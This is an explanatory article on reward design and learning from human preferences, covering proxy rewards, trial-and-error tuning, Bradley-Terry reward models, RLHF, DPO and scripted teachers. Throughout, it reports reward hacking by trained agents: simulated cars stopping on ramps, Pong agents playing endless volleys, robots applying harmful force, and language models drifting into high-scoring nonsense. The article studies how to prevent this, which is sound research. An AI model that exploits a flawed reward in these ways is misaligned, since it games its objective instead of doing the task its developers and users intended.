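Training on mean speed made commutes about 25 times as long as under ordinary driving, as measured by the traffic score, which is total commute time with a minus sign. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, such failures happen because programmers choose a proxy that correlates with the true goal in the behaviour they are used to seeing, but training takes the agent into situations where that correlation no longer holds. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic doesn't reveal the problem with mean speed.

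This explanation suggests a remedy, shown in the fourth column. Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted reward when the agent reached situations that are rare under ordinary behaviour. This worked well in three tasks but recovered little of the possible improvement in the pandemic task. The table also reports the best strength of this penalty for each task. The researchers found that strength by comparing against the true formula, which a programmer in the field would not have.

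### Trial and error

Programmers usually find their formulas by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers designed rewards in published work on self-driving cars. For all eight publications whose design process was described to it, researchers had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, and then adjusted the weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers studied closely fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run, and outsiders can't audit a coded penalty that hasn't been published.

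For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience spend up to an hour each choosing a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. These participants came from four American research universities, and 17 were doctoral students.

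The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its goal is to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. A correct answer was to give 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 whenever it is hungry, and every available algorithm could learn from that. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards to guide the agent.

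One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. Each number looks reasonable for its situation, but the agent adds them up. If the food is nine steps from the water, the agent earns roughly 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 walking to the food and 10 from ten meals, then loses 9 walking back thirsty, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in the same time, so the best policy is never to eat.

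Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. As with the rug, some functions that worked in one layout failed in another. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions worked, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues attribute most of these errors to participants grading each situation separately. In the sessions, 83% of participants reasoned this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Although participants could read every number in their formulas, they couldn't tell from those numbers what the agent would do.

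A reward function tuned by trial and error can also end up working well only with the training method used to tune it. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned with each, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a discarded function scored about 138,000 and the participant's final choice scored about 1,000. The test is strict, because a participant could fail it on an algorithm she never meant to use. Still, a team that changes its algorithm may have to tune its penalties again.

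Language models now do much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes several reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round, a model wrote eight functions for training a robot arm to press a button. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Functions written this way usually outperform those that people write.

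A better search doesn't help if the score it uses is faulty. The comparison included simulated humanoid robots, whose benchmark comes with its own coded reward for tasks such as walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of that reward. Two members of the research team, a small panel, watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one to make the robot hop while facing backwards and one to make it rock in place. These earned about as much, though few people would call hopping backwards walking, so the benchmark's formula was at fault and not just the training.

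### Checking a formula against a person's ranking

Trial and error is slow because each attempt means training an agent. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient checks a formula without any training. A person compares pairs of recorded runs and says which run in each pair is better. The program then computes the return of each run under the coded reward and counts how often the higher return goes to the run the person preferred:

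coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the formula agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the formula rates as equal, and Y is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Calculating it doesn't require knowing the true reward.

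The rug's owner would most like the robot to go around the rug, would next prefer that it take the direct route, and would least like it to refuse the job. Ranking these three outcomes gives three pairs to compare, and the returns are calculated with the same sums as before.

| Weight w | Direct route | Way round | Refusing | Agree (P) | Disagree (Q) | Tied under the formula (X) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
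| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The coefficient identifies the right weight, but it gives the same score to a weight that is too low and one that is too high, so the programmer has to look at the pairs to find out whether to raise or lower it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduced the measure and proved that potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged if all the runs share the same starting conditions. A rug penalty that the robot gets back when it steps off therefore scores 0.33 at any size, the same as no penalty. In the paper's first user study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for the food-and-water task. With access to the coefficient, they chose functions that trained good agents 41% more often.

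Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs. All eleven participants could see the returns their weights gave to both clips in every pair. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

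The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents landed on the pad in an average of 63% of attempts when the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% when the participant had not (p = 0.042). Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The groups were very small, however. The group without the coefficient had five members, and its standard error of 20 percentage points is possible only if one member's agents landed almost every time and the other four members' agents almost never did. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without. The simulation's standard reward led to a landing every time, so even the group with the coefficient fell well short of what a good formula can achieve.

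A high coefficient is evidence of agreement only on the behaviour in the clips. A person who compares recordings of ordinary traffic will mostly agree with the mean-speed formula, because fast traffic usually means short journeys. The disagreement appears only if a clip shows a car parked on the ramp. Muslimani and colleagues take their clips from agents trained with a variety of reward functions, which makes strange behaviour more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it.

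### Costs that are easier to measure than to see

Some harms are easier to penalise with a formula than to judge by watching. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also watched simulated robots that care for patients. Their judgments of whether a robot had done its job correlated only weakly with the benchmark's score, at 0.36, compared with 0.78 for robot arms handling objects. One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned a high score on the main task reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to judge from a video, but a simulator or a sensor can measure it directly, and a programmer can penalise any force above a published pain limit in one line of code.

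Readable weights also help explain what an agent does. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents to drive timidly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using a reward built from named features such as overtaking and collisions. The game's usual reward gives both features a weight of 0.5. The timid version gave overtaking a weight of 0 and collisions a penalty of 2.4, which explains why its drivers kept their distance and finished further back. These weights came from comparisons of recorded races, but anyone can read and change them as easily as hand-coded ones. A faulty formula can therefore be worth keeping as a starting point. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to correct the pandemic, insulin, traffic and tomato rewards without discarding them.

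## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

The rug's owner probably couldn't say in numbers how much she minds the robot crossing it, but she can look at two routes and pick the better one. A program can calculate a penalty weight that accounts for her choices if she makes enough of them. A reward model is trained the same way, except that training adjusts the parameters of a neural network instead of a single penalty weight.

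### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method adjusts its policy to raise the total reward predicted by the current reward model.
2. A program cuts clips from the agent's behaviour, pairs them up and sends some of the pairs to a person, who picks the better clip in each.
3. Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far, and the agent goes on training with the new version.

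The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, because the program took them from wherever the agent happened to be. The contractors who compared them were therefore told to judge only what happened in the clip. For example, an agent got no credit for starting a clip with more lives left in an Atari game. When a person preferred one clip, the program recorded a 1 for it and a 0 for the other. It recorded one half for each clip in a tie and discarded pairs that the person couldn't compare.

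The clips lasted about 1.5 seconds, which was between 15 and 60 steps for the simulated robots and 25 for the games. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clip length at which the time people took to judge grew in proportion to the length. When they tried single frames on the robot tasks, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

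The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people compared clips more consistently. They also tested both kinds of feedback with a scripted teacher, training one reward model on the exact total reward of each clip and another only on which clip had more. On the robot tasks, the model trained on comparisons did much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In the games, neither model was consistently better.

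### The formula and the loss

To predict a choice with the Bradley-Terry model, the program adds up the reward model's outputs over all the steps in each clip, which gives totals R₁ and R₂, and computes

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two clips' totals. If the gap is 0, it predicts an even split. If the gap is 1, it predicts that people pick the clip with the higher total 73% of the time, and if the gap is 2, 88%. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

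Training then looks for rewards that make the recorded choices likely. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the pairs:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the recorded 1 and 0, or one half each for a tie. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the reward model gave a 90% probability to the clip the person picked, and 2.30 if it gave that clip 10%. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on the next adjustment.

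The person never says which moment in a clip decided her choice. The network can infer this only because similar moments appear in many clips, some she preferred and some she rejected.

### A weight for the rug

In the first room, the way round is worth 2 and the direct route is worth 6 − 2w, where w is the penalty for each rug cell. Suppose the program knows the task reward and has to find only w. The owner compares the two routes 100 times, mixed in with other pairs, and prefers the way round 80 times. The best fit makes the predicted probability 0.8, which requires a gap of

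ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The gap between the routes is 2 − (6 − 2w) = 2w − 4. Setting this equal to 1.39 gives w ≈ 2.7, which is inside the range from 2 to 3 that matches the owner's wishes. With a different 100 comparisons, sampling error alone would usually leave the estimate between about 2.4 and 2.9.

The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of noise in the owner's choices. A more general formula divides the gap by a number T, often called the temperature, which the calculation above sets to 1. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain, doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap, so a person who picked the better option 90% of the time would pick it 75% of the time. If the owner's choices are noisier than the program assumes, the same 80 choices out of 100 imply a stronger dislike of the rug.

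| Assumed noise T | Weight implied by 80 choices in 100 | Robot's choice if furniture blocks the way round | Predicted preference for the way round over refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.35 | Crosses the rug | 98% |
| 1 | 2.69 | Crosses the rug | 88% |
| 2 | 3.39 | Refuses the job | 73% |

Whether the robot does the job can therefore depend on what we assume about noise. We can check that assumption with the last column. The route around the rug is worth 2 more than refusing at any weight, because it never touches the rug. If the owner prefers that route to refusing in only 73 of 100 comparisons, a T of 2 fits her better than a T of 1. This check works only if the task reward correctly reflects how much she minds a longer trip and if she is equally inconsistent about every pair.

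The program would learn less about the weight from a perfectly consistent owner. If she preferred the way round 100 times out of 100, a larger w would fit slightly better than any smaller one, and no finite value would be best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that noisy comparisons carry information about the size of a difference in reward, while noiseless ones reveal only the order. In this room, the order of the owner's preferences is enough because it already puts w between 2 and 3.

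A reward model also isn't limited to one weight per rug cell. In the second room, where the direct route crosses a single cell, matching the owner's wishes required a weight between 4 and 6. A network whose input includes the room's layout could learn a different penalty for each room, if the owner had compared routes in both.

### Wrong answers, disagreement and the choice of pairs

Under the plain formula, the chance that a person picks the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. With a gap of 10, it is about 1 in 22,000. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, and one slip at that gap would add 10 to the loss and distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9 × P, which never falls below 5%, so a slip adds at most 3 to the loss. For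 the rug, the assumption changes the fitted gap from ln 4 to ln 5 and the weight from 2.7 to 2.8.

They also trained three networks instead of one, each on a different random sample of the same comparisons. The program put the networks' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the reward. It held back some comparisons from each network's training to check whether the network was learning a general pattern or memorising answers.

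The program also used the three networks to choose which clips to show a person. It drew up ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the person's answer for every pair, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If all three networks give one clip about a 90% chance of being preferred, the person's answer will probably teach them little. If they give it 90%, 50% and 10%, at least one of them can learn from the answer. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it led to worse results than picking pairs at random. They say the program would ideally choose pairs by the amount of useful information expected from the answer.

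### What comparisons cannot reveal

In the rug example, the known cost of a step gave the program a unit for measuring the owner's dislike of the rug. A reward model that learns only from comparisons has no such unit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying all the reward weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper fixes the scale by requiring the weights to add up to 1, while Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to a fixed spread.

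The scale of the reward model's output doesn't affect the best policy if the agent trains on the reward model alone. If a programmer adds that output to a coded reward, the scale does matter, and she has to choose a weight for the output, just as she would for a hand-coded penalty.

Comparisons also can't reveal a constant added to the return of every run. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains why this is often harmless. If people see everything that happens and choose according to the formula, their choice probabilities determine the return of every run up to one shared constant. That is enough to find the best policy, because adding the same amount to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

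*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the constant does cause trouble when it applies to each step and runs differ in length. Suppose the owner compares only clips that are two steps long, and the reward model ends up 0.5 too low on every step. Both clips in each pair lose 1, so the predictions stay the same and no comparison reveals the error. But the direct route takes 4 steps and the way round takes 8. With w at 2.7, the direct route drops from 0.6 to −1.4 and the way round drops from 2 to −2. Refusing still returns 0, so the robot refuses. If the model is instead 1.5 too high on every step, each step on bare floor earns 0.5, and the robot can earn more by wandering than by reaching its goal.

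Comparing whole routes of different lengths would expose this error. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making all runs the same length. In the original robot tasks, for instance, a run ended when the robot fell over. They replaced that rule with a penalty the agent had to learn about. They said they did this because an early ending gives the agent a hint about the goal that didn't come from the comparisons.

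Comparisons can also fail to show which discount factor to use. When each clip is a single step, they contain no information about how much a person minds delay, according to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Christiano and colleagues used longer clips but didn't discount rewards within them, and they set the agent's discount factor themselves, at 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for the games. The choice of discount factor can determine which route is best, as it did for the mall robot.

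People also can't judge what a clip doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on large motor forces from the standard robot tasks because viewers can't see those forces on video.

Finally, a person's choices may not fit any reward. Suppose the owner prefers the way round to the direct route in 80 of 100 comparisons, and the direct route to refusing in 65 of 100. Under the formula, she must then prefer the way round to refusing in 88 of 100. If she does so in only 70, perhaps because she barely looks at those pairs, no three rewards can match all her answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uneven attention generally produces such mismatches. Training still returns a reward model, but it fits the answers only approximately and can even reverse the ranking that people would give after careful thought.

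### Why the comparisons have to continue

The agent changes as it trains, so comparisons of its early behaviour can be of little use for judging what it does later. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It played extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of movements.

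They attribute the volleys to the reward model having learned only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so early clips presumably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and much less that scoring is good. The agent then did very well at the part the model had learned. A scripted teacher supplied the comparisons in this test, and its answers were correct but about the wrong behaviour, so human error can't explain the volleys.

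The program normally spreads the comparisons out over training. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained agent, and the rate then fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after 2 million steps. The games started with 500 comparisons, after which the rate fell more slowly, to one eleventh of its initial level by the end of a 50-million-step run. The reward model for the games trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips didn't outweigh new behaviour. This schedule is a compromise between having a usable reward model early and saving some comparisons for when the agent tries something new.

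### The version for language models

A language model's "run" is usually one prompt and one complete answer. The reward model is typically also a language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model trained with a reward model, in three stages. OpenAI first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. People then ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

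People ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair goes into the same kind of loss as before:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so the reward model overfit when OpenAI mixed them throughout the training data. OpenAI instead kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with 36 pairs didn't count six times as much as one with 6. Comparisons can't detect a constant added to every reward, but the constant is harmless here because each answer gets one reward, however long it is.

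During the last stage, the program subtracts a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting point:

reward = r(answer) − β × [ln π(answer) − ln π_ref(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π_ref(answer) is the probability the starting model gives it, and β is a weight. Averaged over the model's answers, the term in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model in training is ten times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 0.12 when β is 0.05.

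The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that answer, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. The best policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 7.4 times as often as the other if β is 0.05, but only about 1.1 times as often if β is 1.

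Like the rug penalty, the drift penalty is a coded term multiplied by a weight. It penalizes answers that an older model would rarely have written, though people don't object to answers for that reason. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it trained on. Without some such restraint, a language model can end up producing repeated text, a sudden change of language or nonsense that scores well. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same idea when they kept their simulated cars' behavior close to ordinary driving.

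A controller can also adjust the weight β automatically. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes how the first researchers to train language models on human preferences chose a target amount of drift and had a controller raise β when drift was above the target and lower it when drift was below, by at most 2% at a time. This is the same approach as adjusting a penalty weight to meet a limit on harm, except that the limit is on drift.

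### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. The best-known way to do this is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. Its derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(answer) = β × ln [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + a constant for the prompt

The constant is hard to compute because it depends on every answer the model could give. But a comparison involves only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels and never has to be computed. Replacing the rewards in the Bradley-Terry loss with these expressions gives a loss that trains the language model directly on people's choices. The language model also serves as its own reward model, and the loss includes the drift penalty through β.

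DPO is simpler than the full loop and takes less compute, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of answers, which may be unlike those the model gives later in training. It also trains only how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one. Often both become less likely, with the rejected one falling further, and researchers don't fully understand what the model then writes instead. Several comparisons cited in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that reinforcement learning does slightly better. Newer variants collect judgments on new answers during training, and one variant assumes that a set share of the labels is wrong, much as Christiano and colleagues did with their 10%.

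Collecting human comparisons is now a commercial operation. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a fairly small contract as costing around $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. Judges often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but most developers keep only which answer the judge preferred. Meta used these ratings to train Llama 2's reward model, then dropped them for Llama 3 because they no longer helped much. Developers still prefer comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. Llama 2's data came in 14 stages, a slower version of Christiano and colleagues' continuous loop.

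Many teams replace the human judges because of the cost. In most of the popular datasets for DPO, a strong language model judges the answers. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models released in 2025, instead took each chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, so the label depends on which model wrote the answer. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments is unknown for the leading commercial models.

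The drift penalty is also becoming less common in one part of training. Reasoning models and software agents now learn largely from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. These rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the model near its starting point. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit the penalty. He and his colleagues tested a small penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its weight, β, to zero in the final version. Most developers keep the penalty when the reward still comes from a model of human preferences.

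## How do programs imitate a human judge?

A scripted teacher takes a person's place in the training loop by picking whichever clip has the higher total coded reward.

Suppose a programmer builds a scripted teacher for the mall robot from the distance formula, and each clip lasts 50 steps. In the "early clip", the robot spends its first ten steps 10 centimetres from somebody, for a total of −0.5. In the "late clip", it comes that close only on the last step, for a total of −0.05. Given these two clips, the teacher always picks the late one.

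A person comparing two clips might hesitate, remember only how each one ended, decline to choose or press the wrong key. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote five variants of the scripted teacher for B-Pref, each with one human weakness added. The table shows their settings applied to the two mall clips.

| Variant | Human trait | Setting | Answer for the two clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | None | No errors | Late clip, always |
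| Random error | Inconsistency, mostly on close pairs | β = 1 | Late clip, 61% of the time |
| Short memory | Judging by the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 | Early clip, always |
| Skipping | Declining to compare two bad clips | Threshold at 10% of the agent's average | No answer |
| Ties | Calling similar clips equal | Threshold at 10% of the agent's average | Late clip, always |
| Flipped answers | Accidental slips | ε = 0.1 | Late clip, 90% of the time |

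### The five variants

One formula covers both random error and short memory:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(βS₁) / (exp(βS₁) + exp(βS₂))

S = r_H + γr_(H−1) + γ²r_(H−2) + …

Here r_H is the reward at the last step of the clip, r_(H−1) is the reward one step earlier, and so on. When γ is 1, S is the ordinary sum of the rewards.

The rationality parameter β controls random error. It is the inverse of the temperature T in the rug calculation. At 0 the teacher answers by coin toss, and as β grows it approaches a perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues set β to 1, but its effect depends on the units of the reward. The mall formula gives rewards in hundredths, so a β of 1 makes the teacher only slightly better than a coin toss on the two clips. If the programmer multiplied every reward by ten, the best policy would stay the same, but the teacher would pick the late clip 99% of the time.

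To imitate short memory, γ gives earlier steps less weight. At 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip counts for 0.6% as much as the last, and the final ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight. The ten close steps in the early clip then receive a total penalty of about 0.005, while the single close step in the late clip still receives 0.05, so this teacher picks the early clip even though it has ten times as many close steps.

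The skipping variant discards a pair if both totals fall below a threshold. Tasks pay reward on different scales, so Lee and colleagues tied the threshold to the agent's current performance:

threshold = 0.1 × (clip length / run length) × average return

The threshold is a tenth of the agent's average reward over that many steps, so it rises as the agent improves. If the mall robot averages 0.8 over runs of 200 steps, the threshold is 0.02. But any clip in which the robot doesn't reach its goal has a total of 0 or less, so the teacher would skip every pair in which neither clip shows the robot reaching it. That includes most of the pairs that could teach the robot to behave politely. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks that give reward throughout a run.

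In the tie variant, the teacher records one half for each clip if the two totals differ by less than the same threshold.

The last variant computes the right answer and then reverses it with probability ε, however obvious the answer is. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that this differs from random error because it produces labels that no reward function can explain. For example, if ε is 0.1 and there are three clips, one good, one middling and one bad, the teacher picks the good clip over the middling one, and the middling clip over the bad one, 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those rates imply that the teacher should pick the good clip over the bad one 98.8% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time.

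The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers. Skipped questions and ties did much less harm, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot, the methods did better with them than with perfect answers. Training the reward model to expect some wrong answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, helped only slightly.

### Where the settings come from

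The traits are plausible, but Lee and colleagues chose the numbers by hand. They cite general work on human irrationality, not measurements of people comparing clips, and they concede that no single variant may match real behaviour exactly. Their error rate of 10% is higher than the one Christiano and colleagues assumed. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, and so gets an obvious pair wrong only 5% of the time. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, knew of no study that measured fatigue in this setting and found none that measured response biases such as a tendency to agree.

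Later researchers have reused the settings. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) combines all five weaknesses in two noise conditions. The milder one keeps β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and the harsher one uses β = 0.5, γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.2. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on flipped answers because these had done the most damage in B-Pref.

Researchers can't infer these settings directly from people's answers. To count a person's mistakes, they must first know what that person prefers. If they treat the task reward as the correct answer, they count every difference of opinion as a mistake. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that, by that measure, people were wrong in 60% of comparisons in one simulated hand task and 55% in another. Random guessing would be wrong in 50%, so random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain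 these rates.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves a more general limit. It describes a person's choice by three quantities:

log-odds of a choice = attention × difference in reward + default leaning

The rug's owner chose the route around the rug in 80 of 100 comparisons, which gives log-odds of 1.39. She may have given full attention to a difference of 1.39 between the clips, or half attention to a difference of 2.77. She may also have had no preference and simply clicked on the left out of habit, if that clip always appeared there. All three explanations fit her answers equally well, so more of the same comparisons can't show which is right. A researcher needs other evidence, such as which clip she chooses when the two swap sides.

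The choice of simulated errors can determine which learning method looks best. Cheng and colleagues designed their method to filter out flipped answers. It drops labels that differ sharply from the reward model's predictions and reverses the most extreme ones. This works if mistakes are scattered at random, because the reward model learns the general pattern first, which makes the mistakes stand out.

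*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested the filter with scripted teachers whose mistakes depended on what the clips showed. One teacher made more mistakes when the clips were similar, and another when the robot's joint forces differed widely between them. The teachers reversed 10% to 40% of their answers. Some of these patterns were no harder to filter than random flips, but others made the filter perform much worse, and methods with no filter did better in most settings. A reward model can learn a pattern in the mistakes along with the correct preferences.

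These teachers are also hand-made. In one, suggested by Li and colleagues, the probability of flipping the correct answer is 1 divided by the squared distance between the clips, capped at 1. This teacher would always give the wrong answer for nearly identical clips, whereas a person who couldn't tell them apart would be right about half the time.

### What success with a scripted teacher shows

A scripted teacher answers according to a formula that a programmer wrote, and the reward model estimates that formula from the answers. The final score also uses the formula, comparing the agent's return under it with that of an agent trained on the formula directly. The best a reward model can do is recover the formula, so the experiment takes account of what people want only if the programmer included it in the formula.

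Suppose two programmers write scripted teachers for the rug robot, one with a penalty weight of 1 and the other with 2.5. A learning method that works perfectly scores 100% with both. The robot trained by the first teacher crosses the rug every day, and the robot trained by the second goes round it. The owner would accept only the second robot, but neither score reflects that.

Simulated mistakes make the formula harder to recover, but the goal is still to recover it. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) trains on noisy answers from a simulated person but tests accuracy against answers from the formula without noise. The reported accuracy therefore measures how well the method recovers a known reward despite the noise.

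The random-error teacher also makes the test easier in one respect, because its answers come from the same Bradley-Terry formula used to fit the reward model to them. A real person's choices may not follow that formula.

Success with a scripted teacher is still useful because the experiment tests every step of learning from comparisons. If a method fails when the answers are perfect and the goal is a simple formula, its designers have good reason to fix it before paying people for comparisons.

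### Consistent answers give only an order

A perfect scripted teacher, like a perfectly consistent owner, gives answers that show only which clip is better. For the rug, these answers show only that the weight is between 2 and 3. Comparisons in other rooms could narrow that range, because the ranking of the clips changes at different weights there.

Such answers also have no finite gap that fits them best. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times out of five. If p is the probability of a win, the probability of this record is p⁵, which is highest when p is 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only if the gap between the players is infinite. A pair adds 0.31 to the training loss when the gap is 1, 0.0067 when it is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10, but the amount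 never reaches zero.

A finite best fit exists only if, however one divides the players into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A perfect teacher always breaks this condition, because the clip with the highest total never loses. The condition also fails when nobody compares members of one group with members of the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about language models trained on data in which people compare poems only with other poems. No number of these comparisons establishes how a poem ranks against a different kind of text.

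The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a preference for small gaps. One of Glickman's methods adds δ imaginary wins to each side of every pair. After n wins and no losses, the fitted gap between two players is then

gap = ln[(n + δ) / δ]

With δ at 0.5, the gap is 2.4 after five wins and 5.3 after a hundred. The gap therefore depends on δ and the number of comparisons. If the teacher is perfect, the gap doesn't depend on whether the better clip was ahead by 0.01 or by 100.

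Lee and colleagues limited the gap differently, by keeping the reward model's output between −1 and 1 per step. They found that the learned reward rose and fell with the task reward, but on a different scale. The difference in scale doesn't matter if the agent trains only on the learned reward.

### Three annotators made of random noise

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses simulated people for a different purpose. The method treats disagreement among human judges as a warning that a reward may be misleading. The agent moves around a grid where it receives 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for each step and receives 4 for landing on a trap square. The traps represent reward hacking because the agent can collect their reward repeatedly without doing its task.

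Three synthetic annotators score each step. Each one takes what Singha calls the true reward and adds random noise from a bell curve with a mean of zero:

| Annotator | Standard deviation at traps | Standard deviation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High-variance | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The agent ranks its possible actions by a discounted score. With Singha's default settings, this is

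score = estimated value / (1 + model disagreement + annotator disagreement)

Model disagreement is the spread among five value estimates that the agent learns, and annotator disagreement is the spread among the three synthetic scores. Based on the standard deviations in the table, the annotators' scores typically differ by about 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 elsewhere. Their disagreement alone would therefore cut an action's score by almost 40% at a trap and by less than 20% elsewhere. The annotators disagree more at traps because the code makes one of them noisier there, so the noise indicates to the agent where the traps are.

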